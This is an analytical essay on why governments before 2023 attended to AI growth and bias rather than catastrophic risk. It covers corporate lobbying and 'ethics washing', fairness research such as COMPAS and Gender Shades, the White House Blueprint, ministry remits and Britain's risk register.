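Bengio now holds the kind of advisory post that sceptics of superintelligence held in 2016. He chairs the panel that produces the annual review of AI risks that governments commissioned after the British summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The published list includes China but not the United States.

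LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, did not follow them. The 2025 survey of experts cites him as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero. At the end of that year he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start his own, based on the view that language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

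## Industry lobbying and voluntary ethics principles

Some of the sceptics who played down superintelligence worked for technology companies, including LeCun at Facebook and Ng at Baidu. Critics of the industry suspect that companies deliberately encouraged officials to see AI as an economic opportunity that needed only voluntary principles, because they wanted to sell it without binding rules. These critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical principles to delay or replace law.

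### How company money could shape official language

A company can steer governments towards voluntary ethics principles without bribing or deceiving anyone. It funds research on AI ethics and gets to know the academics whom governments consult. It publishes its own principles, and its staff and some of the academics it has funded join official advisory bodies. When campaigners then demand a ban on a product or the right to sue its maker, officials can turn to a milder option they already have, which is guidance on using the product responsibly.

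Some evidence supports each of these steps. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen lists several payments. Google gave Oxford University at least £17 million in the 2010s, mostly for technical research but partly for work on ethics. Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for an AI ethics centre. By 2023 a company could pay a leading academic conference on fairness in computing $75,000 to display its logo and thank it in the opening and closing remarks.

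Companies also supplied advisers. Businesses held nearly half of the 52 seats on the EU's expert group on AI, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. America's National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, included people from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The commission called for far more public spending on AI, which suited their employers. But before any of them could influence its work, Congress had already told the commission to study competitiveness.

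### An account from the MIT Media Lab

*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, December 2019) argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" as a strategic lobbying effort, and that universities lent it respectability. Rodrigo Ochigame, who wrote the essay, spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab.

Ito helped direct a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance, which MIT shared with Harvard. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy on AI. Companies often cited research the fund had supported when they announced their own ethics principles in 2018: Microsoft in January, Facebook in May, and Google in June. Their reputations suffered that year as the public learned that a political marketing firm had obtained the data of more than 50 million Facebook users, that Google was writing software for use in combat zones,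 and that Amazon was selling facial recognition to the police.

Ochigame thinks that companies accept voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that restrict or ban what they sell. For example, San Francisco and several other cities banned the use of facial recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require tests for bias and let companies that passed keep selling the technology.

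The essay's most detailed case is about bail. In 2018 the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded two years earlier, drafted advice to California on software that predicts whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of such software, but the draft treated it as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ito complained privately to a financier that the partnership's staff "water down stuff we try to say", but MIT stayed in the partnership.

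This is good evidence that people inside the system saw what was going on, but weaker evidence of a corporate plan. Most of the $27 million came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, although Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. None of the partnership's major companies sold software for bail decisions, so they had little money at stake in the case. The essay's main disputes are all about existing products, such as facial recognition and military drones, and none involves an attempt to stop a government from thinking about superintelligence.

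### Ethics as an escape from regulation

Governments had their own reasons to prefer principles to laws. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'", but he blamed officials as much as companies. He wrote that ethics was the easy option for officials who were "unable or unwilling" to regulate.

Wagner's main example was the European Commission, which had promised ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it didn't simply call for those rights to be applied to digital technology. Unlike charter rights, which are law, guidelines can't be enforced in court. The Commission had also threatened stricter rules without specifying what would trigger them. Wagner concluded that companies would have to violate these "potential fundamental rights" often and publicly before the Commission acted.

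If Wagner is right about officials, lobbying explains less than its critics suppose, because a government that wanted growth and did not know what to regulate would have welcomed voluntary principles even if no company had proposed them.

Taylor and Dencik's *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), which drew on interviews with people in industry, activists and scholars, found that companies varied considerably in how they used ethics. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti thought criticism of corporate ethics had gone too far. Her *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) accepts that companies were using the word "ethics" to resist regulation, but warns against dismissing moral philosophy for that reason.

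### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the source of the best-known figures on company funding, compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, after reports linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette makers advertised in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts. They then set up a research council, which spent most of its money on subjects other than the effects of smoking. The industry could present the grants as proof of good faith, and they also helped it find scientists who would testify for it.

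To see how well placed technology companies were to do the same, the brothers looked up every tenure-track research professor of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They checked the professors' published CVs and websites for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies at any point in their careers. They counted professors as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

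| Professors | Funding sources known | Funded by a large technology company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 | 77 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 83 | 48 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 33 | 19 | 58% |

The brothers stressed the last figure, which rises to 32 of the 33 when student funding and past jobs are included. But professors working on AI in general were just as likely to have received company money as those who wrote about its ethics, so the figures do not suggest that companies singled out ethicists. Companies seem to have paid for AI research, and some of the people they paid also wrote about ethics.

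The grants could still have had an influence, because a professor who hopes for another may avoid awkward questions, whatever the first was for. Abdalla and Abdalla said they could not prove any intent to manipulate, because the tobacco companies' motives had come out only through litigation and nobody had obtained similar documents from technology companies. One conference rejected their work as "conspiratorial", according to the New Statesman. But soon after the first version of their paper appeared, a leaked document showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" against EU proposals on competition in digital advertising.

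### What companies told officials about catastrophic risk

Ethics washing also came too late to explain some of the main documents, since the White House published its report in 2016 and China published its plan in 2017, before most companies had ethics principles. For the American report, the submissions that companies and their associations sent in that year, some of which MIRI excerpted, are more useful for studying industry's influence.

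The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, fits the theory very well, because it told the White House to disregard catastrophic risk. It said that "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" misunderstood AI by assuming that machines could become sentient, and that the real danger was people using AI badly, through error or malice. The Chamber got the argument wrong, since the danger that Soares described to the White House did not depend on consciousness.

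Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center came closer to ethics washing on superintelligence. He cited OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a sign that private companies were "ahead of the curve" on the subject, and so treated a voluntary industry effort as a reason for the government to hold back. But Hagemann worked for a think tank rather than an AI company, and OpenAI wanted public money for safety research.

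Other companies contradicted the Chamber. Boeing's respondent wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and wanted long-term work on its ethics. X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed the research topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Google DeepMind was working with Bostrom's institute on machines that people could interrupt, and Musk, the most famous person warning about AI, had co-founded OpenAI. An official who consulted only industry in 2016 would have heard about catastrophic risk from several sources.

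### Lobbying over general-purpose AI in Europe

The best-documented lobbying concerns general-purpose AI, which the Commission left out of its original proposal for the AI Act. Minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that the Commission saw no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated". The omission therefore followed from the law's design, though companies had also lobbied during the drafting, mainly to be allowed to assess high-risk systems themselves.

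In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of EU governments, proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose AI systems. Google told the Commission in July that such systems were "not themselves high-risk" and that several of the duties would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose systems. In a paper sent in September, the American government called similar duties "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible".

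OpenAI also lobbied the EU, according to documents that Time magazine obtained (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September it sent a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed many systems that generate text or images as high-risk, and the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain it. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

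In December 2022 the Council put off the question of general-purpose AI for at least a year and a half. Schyns attributes the delay to lobbying, which is plausible but hard to prove, because the Council negotiates in secret and some governments had wanted general-purpose AI left out anyway. More is known about the Parliament, whose members had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists on AI by January 2023, 56% of them with companies and trade associations. Google had the most, with 28, but a consumer organisation came second with 18. Most members did not have to report their meetings, so the true numbers must be higher.

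Neither side said much about catastrophe in this argument. Schyns worried about biased models, false medical advice and the release of personal data, and she opened her report by contrasting "sci-fi images" of self-aware robots with the AI that people already used. The companies resisted obligations, and presumably would have done so whatever harm the obligations were meant to prevent. But duties on the makers of the most general systems were the part of the law that could most easily have been extended to catastrophic risk. Although the companies never mentioned that risk, they may have kept it out of European law for longer by helping to delay those duties.

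### The charge that talk of extinction serves industry

Since 2023, some of the industry's critics have made the opposite accusation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies distract politicians from present harms by warning of future ones. Whereas tobacco companies said the evidence of danger was too weak, AI executives say their products might end civilisation. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the people who build such powerful systems can control them.

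Kayser-Bril's best evidence is a September 2023 speech by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. She repeated the statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in America. Kayser-Bril also notes that Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new models but did not pause.

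He offers no direct evidence of motive, though, and he is wrong to say that American government documents from 2016 never mention the collapse of society as a risk of AI. The White House report of that year discusses human extinction. People with no product to protect, such as Bengio and Hinton, also raised the alarm in 2023.

If, as the two accusations hold, companies benefited from silence about extinction before 2023 and from alarm about it since, their interests alone cannot explain why officials changed the subject. Kayser-Bril's answer is that the AI Act had become a threat to profits. But it was already a threat in 2022, when OpenAI was assuring the EU that its model was not high-risk. OpenAI may have been sincere both times, since a person can consider GPT-3 harmless and fear its successors.

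A simpler theory that covers both periods is that companies resist binding rules on their own products and use whatever arguments are current. It fits what they did after the alarm about catastrophic risk. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that in 2023 companies publicly asked for regulation while privately fighting any rules for the large models behind systems like ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* adds that in early 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary draft code of practice for general-purpose AI without significant changes. The theory helps explain why governments' remedies were so weak, but not why governments worried about bias rather than extinction, because a company can write voluntary principles about either.

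Lobbying grew even as governments paid more attention to catastrophic risk than they had before 2023, which also counts against the idea that lobbying had kept the subject off the agenda. The digital industry's EU lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for, so this is only a rough test.

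Which companies had lobbyists may matter more. Anthropic and OpenAI "hardly spent time in Washington" a few years ago, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying there, including on AI safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports. While governments were writing their strategies, the companies with large lobbying operations mostly sold advertising, software and cloud computing. They could talk to officials about other things without needing to suppress the subject of catastrophe.

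## The priorities of the AI ethics and fairness community

Officials also heard from people who distrusted the technology companies. From about 2016, a growing number of computer scientists, lawyers, journalists and civil rights campaigners studied how software was already affecting people seeking a loan, a job or release from jail. Within a few years, their concerns were roughly what Western governments meant by the risks of AI. One explanation for why governments neglected catastrophic risk is that this work took up all the attention they gave to AI's dangers.

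### The case for present harms

In June 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. She wrote that the loudest voices in that debate were affluent white men, for whom a superior machine was perhaps the biggest threat, but that people who already suffered discrimination had more immediate problems. That October, she and the legal scholar Ryan Calo made a similar complaint in *Nature* about researchers' priorities.

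Campaigners could point to actual victims. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), a statement from the White House's science office, listed older Americans who lost health benefits because an algorithm changed, a student whom a video system wrongly accused of cheating, and fathers whom police wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. The remedies were also familiar. Organisations could test their software for bias, tell people when a computer had helped decide their case, and let them appeal to a human.

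The case also rested on a claim about which risks got attention. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that Bostrom and others had made superintelligence easy to talk about by telling wonderful stories about it, but that the greatest risk did not necessarily lie there. Nobody was telling similar stories about defendants and benefit claimants.

Müller and Spielkamp make a more philosophical objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a recent position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but reject the arithmetic that some philosophers apply to them. In that arithmetic, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the generations who would never be born, outweighs any harm to people alive today. But the worry about extinction doesn't depend on future generations, since a 1% chance of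 killing eight billion people is already 80 million expected deaths. Müller and Spielkamp also object that such probabilities are only personal judgements. This objection is harder to answer and probably mattered more to officials.

### The COMPAS study

In May 2016, ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published the best-known study of a biased algorithm. It examined COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample they checked. Then they looked for new arrests within two years.

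COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which the company labelled medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It had two years of information on 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, scored medium or high | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
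| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, scored low | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All who scored medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

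Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, denied that the score was biased, and the last row of the table helps its case. A medium or high score meant much the same for both races, since 63% of the Black defendants who received one reoffended and 59% of the white defendants did. Both sides had their sums right. For any group,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of those with a medium or high score who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If v and m are the same for two groups, the group with the higher p must have more false alarms, unless the score is never wrong.

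The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation within months, and many computer scientists took up the problem. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, credits the data with fuelling research in the new field of "algorithmic fairness". He also found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which distorts p and v more than the error rates. The remedy was less obvious than campaigners suggested, because the mathematics meant that somebody had to choose which kind of equality matters, though legislators and courts are used to making such choices.

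### Gender Shades

Two years later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. About 80% of the people in one existing test set and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a program could score well overall and still do badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries where many members are women. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale.

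The programs misclassified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but never more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The test photos were official portraits, taken face-on in good light, so the programs would probably do worse on pictures taken in the street. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that errors in matching a suspect's face, a different task from guessing someone's sex, could lead to false accusations. By the end of 2020, the *New York Times* knew of three Black men whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a bad match.

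In this case the remedy worked quickly. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, all three companies had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women.

Officials could act on either study. Both dealt with products already on sale and produced a number that a minister could quote in a speech, whereas nobody could produce comparable figures for superintelligence. Discrimination by race and sex was also already illegal in many settings, so governments had lawyers who knew how to deal with it.

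### From the research to the White House

Some people in this field went on to work in government. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, co-edited the conference volume that included *Gender Shades*, which cited her work and ProPublica's as earlier audits of algorithms. She later became assistant director for data and democracy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Her colleagues there included Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had written with her about removing discrimination from algorithms, and Rashida Richardson, who had led policy research at the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded. The sociologist Alondra Nelson ran the office's science and society division.

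In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its principles for automated systems, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The *Blueprint* sets out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. It describes itself as "non-binding" and is not government policy.

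The office first spent a year consulting people. Friedler gave the welcome at a panel discussion where Gebru spoke, and Christo Wilson, who had edited the conference volume with Friedler, spoke at another. Buolamwini sent written comments on biometric technology. Ziad Obermeyer of Berkeley took part in the panel on health care, and the Blueprint describes a study he led, which found that software used to identify patients who needed extra care gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. The notes to the chapter on discrimination cite neither ProPublica's COMPAS study nor *Gender Shades*, so both seem to have influenced the Blueprint mainly through the field they helped to build.

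The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also cited a 2019 Idaho law as one example of its principles in practice. The law requires proof that a score like COMPAS is free of bias before courts can use it ahead of a trial. It also stops companies from hiding how a score works by calling it a trade secret.

None of the Blueprint's five protections is specifically about catastrophic risk, but the one on safety could have covered it, since it calls for testing before release, independent evaluation and the option of not deploying a system. *Gender Shades* and the Blueprint therefore helped prepare methods that governments could later apply to more powerful systems. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) counts President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the measures that built on the Blueprint, and that order also dealt with dangers from the largest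 models.

### A review of 84 guidelines

The Blueprint's priorities were typical of the period. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 documents that contained ethical principles for AI, including 18 from government agencies and 19 from companies, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No other principle appeared in more than half. Where the documents specified the harm, it was mainly discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury.

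Long-term risk is not one of the eleven principles, and Jobin and colleagues did not count how many documents mentioned it. The collection includes the White House report of 2016, which discusses human extinction, and the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles of 2017, which call for planning against existential risks. Sorting texts into broad ethical principles hides such passages, because they would fall under avoiding harm. The review is therefore good evidence that few organisations gave long-term risk its own principle, but weaker evidence that they never mentioned it. It also covered only documents in five European languages, so it left out any available only in Chinese.

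In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) reduced 47 principles from six lists, including Asilomar's, to five. Their principle of avoiding harm covered privacy, security and "capability caution", Asilomar's advice not to assume a limit on what future AI can do. An ethics framework could thus include long-term risk, though only as one item under a broader heading. At least four members of the group, including Floridi and Virginia Dignum, also sat on the EU's expert group on AI.

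### Attempts at common ground

Some researchers thought it was a mistake to divide the field into near-term and long-term camps. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in 2019 that the two sets of concerns were connected. For example, work on making current systems reliable and open to inspection might help with more powerful systems, and early rules would shape later rules.

In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme. The answers need not go together. For example, a surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow would be an extreme harm, but it might not require general AI.

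Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more practical proposal in 2021, based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement." Sunstein had noticed that people can often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, both camps could call for outside inspection of AI systems, one because of bias and the other because of loss of control. Stix and Maas warned that a divided field would have less influence on policy.

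Proposals for an alliance between the AI ethics community and existential risk researchers had little visible effect on government documents before 2023. Most came from people close to the institutes that studied existential risk. Those institutes had more to gain from an alliance because officials were already listening to the ethics community.

### Whether the ethics community crowded out catastrophe

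The ethics community could have crowded catastrophic risk out of AI policy by setting priorities when no other group was trying to, or by actively keeping a rival group out. The Blueprint is strong evidence that bias researchers helped set priorities, since they worked in the office that wrote it, spoke at its hearings and supplied many of its examples.

If the ethics and fairness community had kept catastrophic risk off government agendas, we would expect to find its members asking officials to drop the subject, or drafts that lost passages on extinction after they objected. Crawford's article comes close to such a request, though she was writing for newspaper readers. She also co-chaired a White House workshop on the near-term effects of AI in July 2016, three months before the American report set superintelligence aside. But the report gave other reasons for that decision, mainly the long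 timelines that private-sector experts had given. The best place to look for deleted passages is the EU's ethics guidelines, because their drafters removed a passage on long-term risk.

None of the institutes that worked on existential risk appears in the Blueprint's lists of organisations that answered its written consultation or met its staff. The consultation was about biometric technology, on which those institutes had little to say, so their absence doesn't show that they were excluded. The list of meetings does include Google DeepMind, whose founders worried about superintelligence.

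Government documents offer mixed evidence that attention to ethics crowded out catastrophic risk. The 2016 White House report and the 2021 British strategy discussed both bias and long-term dangers, so covering one did not rule out covering the other. The OECD's principles and the Blueprint dealt with ethics at length and left out extinction. China's 2017 plan gave little space to either subject, which can hardly be due to American campaigners against biased software.

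Some of the sharpest complaints that talk of future AI risks distracts from present harms came only after ministers had begun to discuss extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a call in a 2023 *Nature* editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Before then, the ethics community had little reason to compete for officials' attention, because most of the attention they gave to AI's dangers already went to its concerns. Without its work, governments would probably have written more about growth, not more about superintelligence. Still, its success may have made it easier for governments to neglect catastrophic risk, because a minister with a set of fairness principles could feel that the risks were being managed.

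Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against Crawford's fear as far as the public is concerned. It is weaker evidence on whether attention to bias kept officials from thinking about extinction, because the experiments tested the reverse effect and the participants were members of the public. An office with a small staff has to choose which subjects to spend a year on, so one subject could crowd out another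 there even if it doesn't among people reading headlines.

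## Which ministries owned AI policy and what they were there to do

An office with a small staff usually chooses its subjects from the matters it is formally responsible for. On this explanation, governments wrote about growth and ethics because the offices in charge of AI dealt with those subjects. Officials in a business ministry ask how to make an industry bigger, and officials in a digital ministry ask who may use whose data. They are not promoted for preventing a disaster that no department is responsible for.

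An official who found Bostrom's warnings about AI convincing would still have had to write about skills and investment, so the focus of these drafts does not show that officials believed AI was safe.

### The bodies that wrote AI policy

Six bodies produced many of the best-known British, European and American documents.

| Body | Belonged to | Purpose | Main documents on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI (2018) | Britain's business and digital ministries, jointly | Carry out the government's deal with the AI industry | National AI Strategy (2021), regulation paper (2022) |
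| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2018) | Britain's digital ministry | Advise on the responsible use of data and AI | AI Barometer (2020), AI assurance roadmap (2021) |
| Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology | European Commission | Build a single European market in digital services | AI strategy (2018), AI Act proposal (2021) |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (1976) | Executive Office of the President | Advise the president on science | Report on the future of AI (2016), Blueprint (2022) |
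| National Institute of Standards and Technology (1901) | US Department of Commerce | Set measurements and standards that help industry | Standards plan (2019), risk management framework (2023) |
| National Security Commission on AI (2018) | Independent, created by Congress | Review AI for national security and defence | Final report (2021) |

The British government saw AI as an industrial opportunity before it had an office for AI. Theresa May created a Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy after the Brexit vote in 2016, and the 2017 industrial strategy made growing the "Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Economy" one of four grand challenges. The deal with the AI industry followed in 2018. The AI Now Institute, the research group Crawford co-founded, finds in a critical history of these policies that they all treated growing the AI sector as the overriding purpose.

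Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) had a wider remit than the Office for AI, whose purpose was more narrowly economic. According to CDEI's *AI Barometer* (2020), under its terms of reference the Centre was to look for opportunities and risks from AI and find gaps in the national response. That wording did not exclude catastrophic risks, but the Barometer examined how five sectors were already using AI and data. The 2021 strategy, which the Office for AI helped to write, did include a section on long-term dangers.

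The EU's treaties partly set the Commission's remit, because the EU can legislate only where they give it the power. For the AI Act, the Commission relied mainly on Article 114, which lets the EU replace differing national rules that get in the way of the single market. The Commission therefore had to justify the Act partly as a way to stop that market from fragmenting. National security remained the responsibility of the member states.

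This helps explain why the proposal reads like a law about products. It doesn't explain why catastrophic risk was missing, because the EU has used the same power to pass safety rules for toys and machinery. The AI Act it adopted in 2024 still had Article 114 as its main legal basis, yet it included extra duties for the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and its preamble mentions problems of human control.

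The White House science office had no duty to promote industry and could advise the president on almost any scientific matter. Its remit was the same when it discussed human extinction in 2016 and when it left the subject out of the Blueprint in 2022. The standards institute belongs to the Department of Commerce, and its stated mission includes promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness. Yet its voluntary framework of January 2023 advised developers to stop work on a system safely if "catastrophic risks are present". The institute spent more than a year writing the framework, most of it before ChatGPT was released.

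The security commission fits the explanation best. It kept to the subjects listed in the 2018 law that created it, which included competitiveness and the escalation of conflicts but not loss of control over AI. However, Congress wrote that list, and the commission's mandate doesn't explain why Congress thought of AI in that way.

### How a danger gets onto Britain's risk register

In Britain, the officials whose job was to think about disasters worked in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments. The secretariat oversaw a classified National Security Risk Assessment and published a shorter version for the public. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) sorts risks into 38 categories, including coastal flooding, pandemics, cyber attacks and strikes, but has no category for AI. The classified assessment of 2019 listed about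 130 risks, and outsiders cannot check whether AI was among them.

The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) explains how a danger got onto the government's list of risks. A department looked for dangers within its own policy area and could propose one if it might plausibly happen in the next two years and do serious harm. The department then wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event excluding very unlikely ones. Experts challenged the scenario, the department scored it from one to five for likelihood and impact, and the chief scientific adviser and ministers signed it off. A lead department then had to plan for it.

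The two-year limit kept general AI out, since officials believed it was decades away. The long forecasts mattered more in this system than they would have to an economist, who would discount the value of preventing a distant loss but not reduce it to zero, as the cut-off did. Roger Hargreaves, the secretariat's director, defended the limit, arguing that officials can say more about a risk over a short period. But Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the Lords that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

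The plausibility test favoured disasters that had already happened. Iceland's volcanoes erupt often, but the 2008 and 2010 registers did not include them. Officials added volcanoes after ash from one eruption closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010. Officials did expect a pandemic, but they planned for influenza because it was the familiar kind. The 2017 register suggested that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. No AI system had caused a disaster on a national scale, so departments had no past case to use in assessing the risk.

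The scoring would also have been a problem, because the scale stopped at five. As a guide, the register gave an event the top score if it killed more than 1,000 people in Britain or cost more than £10 billion. An event with a one-in-five chance each year of killing 2,000 people has an expected toll of 400 deaths a year. One with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing all 67 million people in the country has an expected toll of 67,000. Both would get the top score for deaths, and the first would look worse because it is more likely. Sam Hilton, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, complained to Parliament in 2021 that the capped scales played down the gravest risks. He had interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, some of whom said that decision-makers would not engage unless a risk was concrete and imminent.

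AI also had no obvious department to propose it. The business and digital ministries knew the most about the technology, but they mainly wanted to spread it. The secretariat could not force them to plan for AI's dangers, and Hargreaves described its approach to departments as "carrot rather than stick".

### What the Lords inquiry heard about AI

The Lords report came out of an inquiry into risk planning that began in October 2020, during the pandemic, and heard from 85 witnesses. The inquiry's members were unusually willing to consider extreme risks. One member, the astronomer Martin Rees, had co-founded the Cambridge centre and campaigned for the inquiry with Hilton's help. Another, the former defence secretary Des Browne, was a visiting researcher at the centre.

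The House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021) records a hearing in January 2021 at which a member asked which technological risks the national risk assessment missed. Stephen Cave, who ran a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, thought it was a mistake to look for a single AI risk to put on the chart next to flooding. He compared AI to steam power. A committee on the risks of steam engines 200 years ago, he said, might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the rise of communism. He wanted officials to start from outcomes they feared, such as the collapse of vital infrastructure, and ask how AI might contribute to each. He also warned that giving each risk to one department encouraged the others to ignore it.

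Cave's proposal would have allowed AI to be included. But his examples were disinformation, unemployment and systems too opaque to oversee, and none of the four witnesses mentioned a loss of human control when they answered the question. Simon Beard, from the existential risk centre, criticised the register's short time horizon and its treatment of risks as sudden events. He added that the Ministry of Defence assessed the risks of new technology only under current conditions, although it might use what it bought for decades.

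The committee concluded that the two-year limit led officials to underestimate both slow-moving and unlikely risks. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* made a similar case and asked for a horizon well beyond two years. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records the Lords debate on the committee's report in January 2023, in which a committee member called general AI a "generational" risk for which planning had been inadequate. The government had moved only part of the way towards a longer horizon. When another peer pressed the minister on this in the same debate, she agreed that the main focus was on the next five years.

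### Why competitiveness appealed to governments

Growth was the natural subject for a ministry for growth, but presidents and prime ministers, who could have chosen any subject, wrote about it too. One reason was rivalry between the United States and China. Go originated in China, and Ritchie and colleagues think AlphaGo's win in 2016 helped drive Chinese investment in AI. The following year, Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI. Congress set up its security commission in 2018, and in 2019 President Trump signed an order on "maintaining American leadership" in AI. His administration also tightened export restrictions on Chinese technology companies, most notably Huawei.

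Rivalry between countries makes caution less attractive, because a government that slows down its own AI companies bears all of the lost growth and perhaps lost military strength, while other countries share any gain in safety. That gain may be very small if a rival carries on. A minister can accept this argument without denying that AI is dangerous, and can even conclude that the danger is a reason to go faster.

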